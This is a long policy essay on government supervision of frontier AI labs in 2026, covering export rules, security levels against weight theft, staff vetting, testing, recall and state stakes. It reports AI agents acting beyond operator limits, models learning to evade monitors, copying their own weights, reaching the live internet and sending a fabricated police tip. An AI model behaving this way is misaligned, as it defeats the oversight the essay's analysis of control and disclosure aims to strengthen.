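The Chinese state also controls AI, but for different purposes. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China must keep its output in line with "core socialist values". If a service could influence public opinion, the company must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The rules exempt research that a company doesn't offer to the public. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, promises state support for AI research and computing infrastructure and calls for stronger risk monitoring and security supervision.

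Beijing also tries to keep technology and people from leaving, a sign that it regards AI know-how as strategic. In 2020 it added algorithms for personalised recommendations to its list of restricted technology exports. In January 2026 the Commerce Ministry said it would examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, complied with Chinese rules on technology exports and foreign investment. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States.

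Yet Moonshot and Z.ai still published the weights of their strongest models in the summer of 2026, so people abroad could download for free what was built with the same expertise Beijing was trying to keep at home. The publicly visible restraint on GLM-5.3 came from Z.ai itself, which held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Two weeks is enough to catch an obvious problem but, by the calculation above, not enough for most defenders to install anything.

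Beijing could change this policy at any time and tell its labs to keep their best weights private. An American restriction would then stay effective for longer without any change in American law. Companies abroad could keep using the Chinese models they had already downloaded, but would have to look elsewhere for newer versions.

### Europe regulates a product, Britain tests it

The European Union's AI Act treats a general-purpose model as a product that has to be safe enough for the European market. Every provider must document its model and publish a summary of its training data, though open-weight providers are exempt from some of the paperwork. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training compute exceeds 10^25 operations, a tenth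 of the American threshold, and lets the European Commission designate other models.

Since August 2026 the Commission has had powers to enforce these duties. It can demand information, test a model, fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and restrict or recall the model. It therefore has a clearer legal power to take a model off its own market than any American official had in June. But the Act excludes systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes. It also doesn't regulate who outside Europe may have a model, or let the Commission make an American company supply one.

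Open-weight models are also a problem for European officials. Epoch AI estimates the training compute of DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5 at between 4×10^24 and 6×10^24 operations, so the Act wouldn't presume that any of them poses a systemic risk. If the Commission designated one as a systemic risk and then ordered its recall, it could act against the developer and companies offering the model in Europe, but copies already on private computers would keep working.

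Britain relies on testing. Its AI Security Institute works with developers to examine models and publishes much of what it finds, but it doesn't license models. When the institute issued its first report on frontier trends in December 2025, its parent department, DSIT, said in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the report was "not intended to make policy recommendations". Other parts of government give the advice. After the December test, the National Cyber Security Centre told British organisations to revisit their risk assessments, but warned them not to take the result as proof that AI could reliably break into any well-defended company.

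Britain's tests have influence because other people act on them. Defenders, for instance, can use the institute's figures for the open-weight lag to estimate how long they have to prepare. The institute's weakness is that the most important models belong to American companies, so a decision in Washington can determine what it gets to test.

### Allies who lost access

The June order did not distinguish between allies and adversaries. A British bank and a Chinese intelligence officer both needed a licence, and a European company couldn't get Mythos 5 back on 26 June because the approved list contained only American organisations. On 22 June, during the shutdown, leaders of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would dramatically accelerate cyber threats within months. Four of those governments were being asked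 to prepare while companies in their countries could not use two of the best tools for the job.

A company abroad can lose its American supplier on a Friday evening through no fault of its own. Running an open-weight model on its own servers removes that risk. AISI, which is part of an allied government, says one benefit of open models is that they offer "a dependable base that providers can't change or deprecate". Open models are also good enough for much ordinary work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, considered GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agentic tasks on which Anthropic had built its revenue. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warned that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to cheaper Chinese open-weight models. If a control sends customers to Chinese models,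 American companies lose revenue and Washington loses the ability to monitor those customers or cut them off.

This argument is plausible, but the comparisons of quality and price show that customers could switch, not how many did because of the June order. Lower prices would have attracted some customers anyway.

Supporters of controls reply that open access also serves criminals and hostile states, and that nobody can withdraw it later. Users can remove an open model's safeguards, and Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from helping with attacks even when they were in place. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports both sides of this dispute. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions. Papadatos, a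 critic quoted in the article, calls this overstated because a hospital can't adapt as quickly as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week.

Papadatos is right about hospitals, as the table of update speeds suggests, but his point supports not publishing dangerous weights more than it supports withholding hosted American models. The White House review is poorly suited to preventing publication because, according to The Next Web, it reportedly doesn't cover open models so far. Washington can easily restrict its own companies' hosted models, where the companies can log requests and ban users, but it has much less power over open models, which nobody can monitor.

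The two sides also worry about different levels of ability. A software company in Munich that loses Fable 5 can write most of its code with GLM-5.3, and a gang that wants to rob a small, poorly defended firm can use Kimi K3. Blocking the American model does little more than inconvenience either of them. It matters more to people who need abilities that only the newest models have, such as a foreign intelligence service looking for unknown software flaws, or engineers at an allied browser company or bank trying to find them first. A restriction that lets vetted allied defenders keep access would still impose most of the delay on the intelligence service but spare the engineers. Lutnick's list of 26 June did this for American organisations, and it could have included allied ones.

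## What state supervision would change inside a laboratory

In 2026 the US government mostly intervened once a lab had finished a model and wanted to sell it. Full state supervision would begin months earlier and affect where staff work, whom the lab can hire and what its researchers may publish. Suppose an American lab with 1,000 employees is planning its next frontier model. About 300 of them will work on it directly, training will take three months, and the lab intends to sell hosted access afterwards. The table follows the model through eight steps.

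| Step | Officials involved | Cost to the lab | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of the training run | Commerce Department | A few staff, little delay | No federal duty since January 2025; proposed |
| Secured computing site | Pentagon or Energy Department, with the NSA | Years of construction | Labs have some of the measures; the highest level is only proposed |
| Vetted personnel | CISA and the Pentagon's vetting agency | Repeated checks on hundreds of people | Government clearances exist for classified work; wider vetting is proposed |
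| Monitored training | CAISSI and the NSA | Monitoring staff, possible pauses | Voluntary guidance exists; outside auditors are promised |
| Government testing | CAISSI and the NSA | Up to 30 days | Exists, formally voluntary |
| Staged release | NSA and White House | No fixed limit | Exists, formally voluntary |
| Incident reports | CAISSI, the NSA and CISA | Investigators and record-keeping | California requires some; the new federal reports are voluntary |
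| Recall | Commerce Department | Loss of the product | Used once, on disputed authority; a purpose-built power is proposed |

Notifying the government of a training run is the easiest step, because the lab knows the size of the run in advance and a few people could write the kind of report that Biden's order required. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists a more demanding version, in which organisations doing high-risk work would register their research plans and have them reviewed. This could slow the lab considerably, because researchers run many small experiments before a large training run and change their plans when they see the results.

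### Five levels of security

The usual vocabulary for the second step comes from RAND, which interviewed 32 experts for its 2024 study of model weights. Each security level (SL) describes the strongest attacker that a system can probably resist:

1. SL1 stops amateurs.
2. SL2 stops professionals looking for an easy target. The lab gets the basics right, such as email security and passwords, and keeps every copy of the weights on a few monitored systems.
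3. SL3 stops criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Staff can use the weights only through software that makes them hard to copy, and an attacker has to defeat two independent layers of security.
4. SL4 stops most ordinary operations by leading intelligence agencies. Hardware limits how fast data can leave, nobody may bring a personal device near the weights, and the lab vets its investors and sometimes tests its employees' integrity. There are four independent layers.
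5. SL5 could plausibly stop most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority. The weights sit on a completely isolated network, everyone who enters is under supervision, and there are eight independent layers.

The number of layers rises so steeply because a state's hackers may know many software flaws that nobody else has found. RAND's experts largely agreed about the first two levels but disagreed sharply about the last two. Some thought SL3 measures would keep out any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a leading state's top-priority operation. Some also wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable.

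Estimates of the labs' security levels have risen, though none is an audit. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) put the companies below SL3. By mid-2026 *Closing the AI Security Gap* put them at roughly SL3, and credited Anthropic with some SL4 measures, such as letting only approved programs run. Even SL3 may be too high. The same essay recounts that in April, on the day Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, an unauthorised group reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access. The group used the model and is not known to have copied its weights, but SL3 is supposed to deal with this kind of misused access. The speaker in *Security* said that some researchers still kept weights on their own laptops, which would fail even SL2.

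### Building the secure site

Nobody has reached SL5, and RAND said in 2024 that it was not yet possible. A non-profit task force of lab security staff, data-centre operators and government specialists is trying to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attacker with several years, up to $1 billion and the equivalent of 1,000 experts.

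Under that draft, our lab would develop the model on a network with no outside connection. Every room with access to the network would meet the construction standards for rooms where American intelligence secrets are handled, with interlocking doors, no wireless devices and, as a rule, no windows. The weights would sit in a more restricted "weight enclave", where only tested and signed code can run. Many researchers work by typing commands and seeing what happens, which they could not do there.

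Each enclave has to be in a single building. Large transfers between enclaves would travel on encrypted drives, and Thiergart and colleagues admit that this may rule out training one model across distant data centres. Some of the hardware doesn't exist yet. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend partly on the computer around them for protection, and chip makers need years of notice to change that.

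The physical limit on outgoing data is probably the cleverest part of the design, because it works even if an attacker has defeated everything else. The time needed to steal the weights over the network is

time = size of the weights ÷ permitted rate.

If the weights take up 2 terabytes (2×10^12 bytes) and the link allows 10 megabytes a second, a thief needs a little over two days to copy them. At 100 kilobytes a second, the same theft takes 231 days. Open-weight models have recently taken four to seven months to match closed ones on cyber tasks, so a thief might be able to download a comparable model before the slower copy finishes.

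But the limit also applies to customers. A token of text takes about four bytes, so 100 kilobytes a second allows 25,000 tokens a second. If each user receives 50 tokens a second, the enclave can serve 500 people at once. That may be enough for the lab's own researchers, but it is far too little for a product with millions of users. This is one reason RAND's experts argued so heatedly about rate limits.

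Selling hosted access therefore creates a problem for our lab, because it has to run the model on machines that customers can reach over the internet. RAND found that serving customers at SL5 would need further research, so the strongest protection is available mainly for models that a lab uses only internally. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues for protecting internal models first anyway, because they include versions without safeguards, versions that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave, and models with access to the lab's own training systems. Thiergart and colleagues also have internal use in mind, and expect a lab whose AI does most of its research to gain more from using the model than from selling it.

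The government would have to help with most of this. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes that the Pentagon or the Energy Department begin with small pilot sites that can run models but not train them. Full-scale sites would follow and cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them with companies, much as it uses contractors to run the nuclear laboratories. The NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would test the most important systems every quarter by attacking them, using undisclosed software flaws and physical break-ins that no commercial tester could attempt.

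Nevo helped write RAND's security levels, so his support for reaching the highest one isn't independent evidence. The same caution applies to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), because several of its authors work for a company that sells security assessments to AI labs, as they disclose. The paper reports what more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society thought mattered most. The priorities included public investment in security that companies can't justify commercially. The argument for public money doesn't depend on who makes it, though. A company bears only part of the harm if a foreign state steals its model, so it will tend to spend too little on preventing that.

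### Who may work on the model

Locking the building does little to stop a spy who works in the laboratory. One way to reduce that risk is to require government security clearances. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* says that applicants may be asked about their finances, sexual preferences and drug habits, and that staff may need permission to travel to a scientific conference abroad. It predicts that such rules would severely damage recruitment, retention and the speed of research.

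The SL5 draft sets out a private version of this system, with five tiers of staff. All staff fill in a disclosure form modelled on the government's, and investigators interview people in the top two tiers and their references. Staff in the third tier and above also report foreign contacts. Those in the fourth and fifth tiers also give notice of travel, and those in the fifth face restrictions on later employment.

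Only people in the top tier may enter the secured rooms without an escort, and all access to the network is in those rooms. Read literally, this means that each of the 300 people working on our lab's model must either reach the top tier or be escorted by someone who has. Top-tier staff must be rescreened every 13 months, so if all 300 reached that tier, the lab would rescreen about 277 people a year, or more than one every working day. Two authorised people must also be present at all times, which for one room takes 336 hours of work a week, or more than eight full-time jobs before allowing for holidays and illness.

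All this may still miss a trained foreign agent. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) concedes that even world-class personnel security cannot eliminate that risk, and a company can search only records it can legally access. Thiergart and colleagues therefore leave open whether SL5 is possible without government vetting. Nevo proposes that CISA and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which runs background checks for the Pentagon, design a screening process for AI staff. Congress might have to change employment law to allow it, but he points out that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules provide a precedent.

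Vetting asks whether a particular person can be trusted. Nationality rules exclude whole groups, and American AI depends heavily on people born elsewhere. No lab seems to publish its own share of foreign staff, so the available figures are substitutes:

- About 70% of college-educated technology workers in Silicon Valley were born outside the United States, and non-citizens earn most American doctorates in AI-related fields, according to Lawfare.
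- The Institute for Progress, a think tank, counted 42 American companies on a 2025 list of leading AI start-ups and found that 25 had an immigrant founder (IFP is its usual abbreviation).
- All 11 researchers whom Mark Zuckerberg named for Meta's superintelligence lab in June 2025 were immigrants, and seven were born in China, as The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) reports.

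Many people born abroad have become citizens, so the effect of a rule depends on whether it goes by birthplace, citizenship or immigration status. Export law treats permanent residents like citizens, whereas a full security clearance normally requires citizenship. Suppose a lab has 300 researchers and 150 were born abroad, of whom 50 are now citizens, 40 are permanent residents and 60 hold temporary visas. A deemed-export rule would cover the 60 visa holders. A clearance requirement would exclude both the visa holders and the permanent residents, who make up a third of the team. A ban on staff born in rival countries could also remove American citizens.

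Anthropic experienced the first of these rules in June 2026, when the order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 covered its foreign employees for two weeks. Rozenshtein warned at the time that such a control could bar some of the researchers needed to fix the fault that worried the government, and would eventually make it very hard to hire foreign talent. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* criticized Washington's "mixed messages" about whether foreign staff can keep contributing to frontier AI. Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that Chinese companies and universities have caught up enough to offer work that was rarely available there five or ten years ago. A rule meant to keep knowledge from China could therefore lead the researchers it excludes to take that knowledge there.

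Our lab could try to limit the damage by separating classified work from the rest. A small cleared team would handle the government's secret tests and military contracts, while everybody else worked on the ordinary product. Anthropic's clearance to handle top-secret material took 18 months, so the lab would have to apply long before it planned the model. But if the NSA found a flaw using a classified test, it might be able to explain the flaw only to the cleared team, and not to the uncleared engineer who wrote the faulty safeguard.

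### Watching the training run

Once training begins, the lab has to guard against its own model. After the summer's breaches, three agencies published ten voluntary practices on 16 October 2026. ExecutiveGov reports that CAISSI wrote them with the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center and CISA.

The practices introduce the term "SI control incident" (SI means super intelligence). National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes this as an incident in which an agent takes significant action without instructions and breaks the limits its operator set. The AI system causes the incident, rather than being the target as a computer system is in an ordinary cyberattack. The definition excludes cases where an outsider tricks the agent, for instance by hiding commands in text it reads, because the agent is then following someone's instructions.

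Our lab would do most of the work before the training run. It would give each agent access only to what its task requires, send all network traffic through a monitored gateway and watch especially for ways a model could copy its own weights. Its engineers would assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in these controls. Senior managers would have to judge the risk acceptable before training could start, though one assessment can cover several runs.

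During training, the lab would record what agents do and how they reason, and store those records where the agents can't reach them. It would also plant "canaries", decoys that raise an alarm if an agent gets somewhere it shouldn't. When an alarm went off, the lab would shut down the affected agent, pause similar ones and preserve the evidence. Before restarting, it should be able to show that the repaired controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's actions against them.

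The agencies also warn that if a lab simply penalises a model during training each time a monitor catches it misbehaving, the model might learn to avoid the monitor and continue to misbehave. The practices therefore call for recovery methods that neither reinforce the bad behaviour nor make it harder to detect.

These are sensible instructions, but no official checks whether a lab follows them. The agencies ask labs to report voluntarily to CAISSI and the NSA after making any report the law requires. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga says the document is written for labs, although about half of the roughly 30 incidents that four labs disclosed between July and October reached outsiders. He also says it neglects the login credentials that agents use to act on other people's systems. His company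 has an interest in selling such protection, but his complaint about victims is fair. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISSI's parent body, plans to revise its general guidance on incidents and may add a section on harmful AI behaviour, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a lab during development, with access to its training records and unreleased models, so they could check what voluntary reports leave out. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the October practices recommend independent auditors and evaluators. Signatories of the September Accord have promised to hire auditors. Neither the practices nor the Accord requires anyone to be based in the lab. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* describes auditors placed in high-risk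 organisations, AI-assisted code reviews, and employee-monitoring software that inspectors oversee.

An on-site evaluator can see things that a visitor testing the finished model can't. *Closing the AI Security Gap* points out that some internal models may never be evaluated, because the lab doesn't intend to release them. An on-site evaluator could ask for a list of every model in use and notice if one was missing. They could also see whether managers had overruled a warning.

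However, each evaluator adds to the number of people with access, which the site's designers want to keep as small as possible. An evaluator who depends on the lab for pay and office space may also grow reluctant to embarrass it. The arrangement is much more useful if somebody else pays the evaluators and they can report to officials without the lab's permission. It would also help to give them a right to publish, after a check for details that would assist a thief.

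### Testing, release and recall

Once our model is ready, it goes to government testing, the part of the process that already exists. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, describes agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow tests before and after release, some of them in classified facilities. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, so the testers can see what the model could do if someone bypassed them. The lab then has to hand over a more dangerous model than the one it will sell, so the testers' security has to be as good as the lab's.

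The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets and applies the June executive order's threshold, so nobody outside the agency can catch its errors. It proposes bringing in research centres the government already funds, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure buildings and take no money from AI developers. Officials would still make the final decision. An extra assessor would take time, but it would give our lab a second opinion without making the test public.

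If the model is covered, trusted partners get it after the government's review, and the public has to wait until the partner stage ends. There are no public criteria for choosing the partners. The Federation wants published criteria based on what an organisation does, so that a hospital network or a power company could tell whether it qualifies.

Recall is the last safeguard, and it depends on the earlier ones. If an official orders a model withdrawn, the lab can switch it off for everyone it serves within hours, as Anthropic did in June. But if someone has already stolen the weights, they can keep using the model after paying customers lose access. A government that wants recall to work reliably therefore has good reason to care about SL4 and SL5.

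### What secrecy prevents and what it hides

Isolation helps contain the models as well as prevent theft. According to TechRadar, Anthropic's test machines were connected to the live internet because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner, while the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. On a network with no outside connection, that mistake could not have let them reach anyone else's computers. Thiergart and colleagues say that defences against spies and against disobedient models overlap substantially, though their first draft has no measures aimed specifically at the models. I think this is the best argument for the expensive parts of supervision, because it holds even for people who doubt that China is trying to steal the weights.

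The argument for secrecy is weaker for ideas. RAND has a second set of five levels for research insights, which are partly in people's heads and so can't be fully protected by limiting bandwidth. Publication review is an obvious way to protect them. Someone would check each paper or talk for anything that might help a rival before the lab's researchers could submit or present it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* also includes publication review for controlled research.

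The review could protect a valuable lead when a paper is about training a model with half the chips. A paper explaining why a monitor failed to notice an escaping agent is harder to judge, because it might help an attacker avoid such monitors, but every other lab with the same monitor needs to read it. A reviewer who will be blamed for a leak, but get no credit for a repair at another company, has a strong incentive to block publication.

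Labs have been slow to disclose failures even without such rules. TechRadar's article says a fabricated tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia about a breach, and Google took about four months to confirm one involving its Gemini model. If officials could classify incidents, a lab would have a lawful reason to wait longer, and an agency that had approved the training run might welcome the delay.

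A better rule would let our lab keep its training techniques secret while publishing when an agent escaped, whom it affected, how long the monitors missed it and what has changed since. The October practices already ask for public disclosure as early as feasible, where appropriate. Congress could make that disclosure mandatory, set a deadline for it, and require any official who wants to withhold a detail to say in writing which one and for how long.

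## Ownership, competition and the role of private firms

A lab could accept vetted staff, government testers and a recall power and still belong entirely to its investors. Some politicians, and one of the labs, want the government to own a share as well. Whether that would help depends on what ownership gives a state that supervision can't.

### Five arrangements

The US government already deals with important suppliers in at least five ways.

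| Arrangement and example | Who pays | Who decides on release | Who is liable for harm | How the state can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial supplier: Microsoft selling office software | Customers and investors | The company | The company, up to the value of its assets | It stops buying |
| Defence contractor: Lockheed Martin | Mostly the Pentagon | The government | The contractor, with some protection if it followed official specifications | It ends the contract |
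| Regulated utility: an electricity company | Customers, at prices a commission approves | The company, under the regulator's rules | The company and its insurers | Legislators repeal the rules |
| State shareholding or veto share: Intel, US Steel | Investors, sometimes including the state | The company, unless the state has a veto | The company; the state can lose its investment | It sells the shares or gives up the veto |
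| State-owned laboratory with a contractor: Los Alamos | Taxpayers | The government | Mostly the government | It closes or sells the laboratory |

Frontier labs still sell mostly to commercial customers. *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (Observer, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 at $33.2 billion. Its Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million, or about 0.6% of that. Lockheed Martin has to accept the Pentagon's conditions because the US government buys most of what it makes. Anthropic could afford to lose its contract, so officials had to threaten it with something other than cancellation.

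Utility regulation usually includes price controls, which make little sense for labs that compete with each other. But a utility also needs permission to operate, and normally has to give notice before it cuts off service. Regulators could apply either rule to labs without controlling their prices.

The US government has taken two kinds of stake in private companies. In 2025 it converted $11.1 billion of subsidies into a stake of nearly 10% in Intel, with no board seats (Thubron, 2026, *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*). Taxpayers share in the gains, but officials have little say in the company. The government also holds a special share in US Steel with veto rights, which it used to stop the company closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois.

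The government can give up ordinary shares fairly easily. It sold its last shares in General Motors in 2013, four years after rescuing the company. But a veto has no market price, and an administration that finds it useful has little reason to give it up. The government has owned Los Alamos for more than eighty years, under several different contractors.

### Soft nationalisation

In 2024 the research group Convergence Analysis predicted "soft nationalisation", in which the US government gradually gains control over what the labs do while investors keep most or all of the ownership. The group described 13 sets of policy levers, each running from mild to severe. The levers for controlling who a lab's customers are begin with a duty to tell agencies who the main ones are, followed by identity checks, government approval of large contracts, lists of forbidden or permitted customers, and finally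 a government agency as the only distributor.

The group expected officials to use these measures as their security worries grew, and to turn to full ownership only as a last resort. Nationalisation could damage the American lead in AI, and companies such as Google were worth over $1 trillion and had built their plans around their AI labs.

The general prediction has been mostly right so far. By the end of June 2026 the Commerce Department had a list of permitted customers for Mythos 5, and the government owned no part of Anthropic. But the government imposed a worldwide licence requirement in one evening and loosened control less than three weeks later, rather than increasing control gradually. The group also assumed that the government would choose measures to meet a security need, but the federal court in California found that it had used some of them to punish criticism. The government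 has not made clearances compulsory, placed its own members on company boards or required permits for training runs.

The theory is also very hard to disprove, because almost anything short of a takeover counts as soft nationalisation. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, counts subsidies and export controls, and concludes that nationalisation has already begun. By that standard, requiring Nvidia to get a licence to sell a chip partly nationalises the company. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns that the word "nationalisation" can obscure as much as it clarifies. Critics of the 2024 forecast objected that a government truly frightened of superintelligence would find a way around the legal and financial obstacles, but nothing in 2026 has tested that claim.

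### Proposals for a public stake

The largest demand has come from Senator Bernie Sanders, who proposed in June that the government take 50% of the big AI companies and put the shares in a sovereign wealth fund, partly to help the workers AI affects most. Dolan reports in *Automatic for the people?* that President Trump said his and Sanders's economic ideas "aren't that far apart". By then, senior officials had held preliminary talks with AI companies about a voluntary transfer of shares, which might pay dividends to American households.

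OpenAI's Sam Altman took part in those talks, and Anthropic reportedly did not. In April OpenAI had proposed a Public Wealth Fund to give every citizen a stake in AI's growth. By July it was suggesting that each leading lab give the government a 5% stake, according to a Financial Times report described in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). The plan would need approval from Congress. Chivers (2026), in *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake*, notes that Sanders also wants board seats, and that Dario Amodei of Anthropic has instead suggested taxing AI firms to pay for a universal basic income.

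Kalash describes a narrower version, in which the state takes small non-voting stakes only in firms that benefit from public computing power, contracts or energy support. India may do something like this with Sarvam AI, a domestic lab that has received public support. In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) defend public shareholdings more generally and say critics overlook their "civic dividends".

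Most of these proposals concern who gets the money, and a tax could raise revenue without making the government a shareholder. Only the board seats Sanders proposes would give the state a say in model releases.

A stake also gives the regulator a financial interest in the company it regulates. At its listing price in November, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion, so a 5% stake would have been worth $55 billion. If a shutdown like the one in June took 10% off the share price, the government would lose $5.5 billion on that stake, or $55 billion if it owned half the company. Officials might hesitate to recall a dangerous model, or be tempted to treat a lab the government partly owned more leniently than its competitor. If every lab gave up the same percentage, as OpenAI suggests, officials would have less reason to favor one lab, but they could still hesitate to order a recall.

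### Thierer's case against government control

Adam Thierer set out the opposing case on 8 June for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. He rejects both partial and full state ownership. He argues that competition shows which ideas work, whereas if the government held a stake, officials would have to decide which firms and technical approaches deserve support. Companies would then put their effort into pleasing those officials.

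He draws on the economist Alfred Kahn, who wrote in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry comes to confuse the public's interest with that of the existing companies. President Carter later appointed Kahn to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes and fares. Kahn concluded that the airlines had captured the board so thoroughly that only abolishing it would help passengers.

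Thierer's other main worry is speech. If the government can use a special share to keep a steel plant open, he reasons, it could use a stake in an AI company to influence the answers people get from the company's models. He would address concerns about AI with broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

The airline history supports only part of this. Congress abolished the board that set fares, but airlines still need federal safety certificates, so the history is good evidence against letting officials choose prices and competitors but weak evidence against licensing for safety. The argument about speech is more persuasive, although officials put Anthropic under great pressure in 2026 without owning any of it. A government stake would let them apply pressure less visibly, because a large shareholder can telephone the chief executive without issuing an order that a judge could review.

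### What it would cost to buy and run a lab

Anthropic listed on 19 November. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that it raised $81.3 billion by selling shares at $83, and another $26 billion privately from companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and Google's parent. If Congress forced a sale, the Constitution would require fair compensation, probably near the market value. Compensation at the listing price would equal about eleven years of spending at the Manhattan Project's peak rate, scaled to today's economy.

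The government could not gain control of Anthropic just by buying shares. The company's seven founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes, and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors. The founders could still outvote an investor who bought every ordinary share. Sanders's proposed 50% stake would therefore give the public half the profits but not control, unless his law also changed the voting rights.

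The running costs might be a bigger obstacle than the price. Anthropic has committed to spend $900.9 billion on purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with some payments due as late as 2045. Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027. The company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or $67.8 billion a year at that rate, slightly less than the amount due. It also had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments before it sold the shares.

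A private company can hope that growth will cover its costs, but a secret government project could not, because it would have no customers. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, including $2.4 billion on serving paying customers, according to *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test* (Grandhi, 2026). A state owner that stopped selling to the public would have saved that $2.4 billion, or 27% of the computing bill, but given up $16.3 billion in revenue.

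The government would also have bought models that lose their value quickly. Models less than six months old brought in over 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the September quarter. The government would need the staff to keep producing new models, and those staff could leave for a competitor.

These figures cover one lab, and OpenAI was also expected to sell shares. They make a purchase look unattractive but not impossible, since Congress could pay over many years or cancel some of the computing contracts. But a state that mainly wants a veto can get one far more cheaply by passing a law.

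Public investors may make that law harder to pass. An essay in Common Dreams, written before the listing, argued that once pension funds own shares in the labs, millions of households will have a reason to oppose a slowdown. It proposed that Congress ban share offerings by frontier developers until it had created a federal licence, as it once required railways and electricity companies to get approval before issuing securities. The licence would include a power to pause training that no computing contract could override, and that power could still apply to Anthropic.

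### Whether supervision favours the largest labs

Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics, a research centre sceptical of heavy regulation, approved of the June executive order because it was voluntary. But in *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), he warned that the review could become a bottleneck that only the best-funded companies can get through. He compared the review with the encryption controls of the 1990s and the Clipper Chip, a government-designed encryption device that let officials decode messages. In his view, such schemes start as security measures and end up protecting established companies.

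The arithmetic supports him on fixed costs. Suppose that review staff and extra security cost any lab $20 million a year. Anthropic earned that in under three hours in the third quarter of 2026, but in 2023 it would have been almost half of the company's $41 million annual revenue. Investors might have covered the bill then, but they would have had less reason to back a third or fourth company facing the same costs.

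The effects of delay are harder to compare. If a model earns most of its money in its first six months, a 30-day wait takes up a sixth of that period. Making every lab wait does little to change their order, but a lab that has to wait alone can lose customers to a competitor. Waiting alone also hurts a company with a single product more than it hurts Google.

The choice of trusted partners can also give some businesses an advantage over others. A bank with early access can repair its systems months before its rivals, and can tell its clients that it has. Several partners in Project Glasswing had other interests in the model. Grandhi describes Amazon as Anthropic's investor, lender, cloud provider, marketplace, customer and competitor. Amazon and Google each held Anthropic shares worth over $100 billion at the listing price.

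These overlapping interests make it hard to argue that Amazon reported the Fable 5 bypass just to hurt a rival. But outsiders cannot tell whether officials gave Amazon's report more attention than they would have given a small security firm's. Restricting partners to defensive work, as Glasswing did, reduces the commercial advantage but does not remove it.

### When a model disappears

Business customers now have to plan for the possibility of another sudden shutdown like the one in June. Nearly 12,000 customers each spend more than $100,000 a year with Anthropic, and together they provided 74% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. Many have no long-term contract, so they can switch to another provider. Almost half of the revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, where competing models are often available on the same account.

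Large customers can switch quite fast. Fortune (2026) reports that by mid-June, less than four months after Hegseth's order, the Department of War said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned in the prospectus for its share sale that government action could reduce its revenue and disrupt its business.

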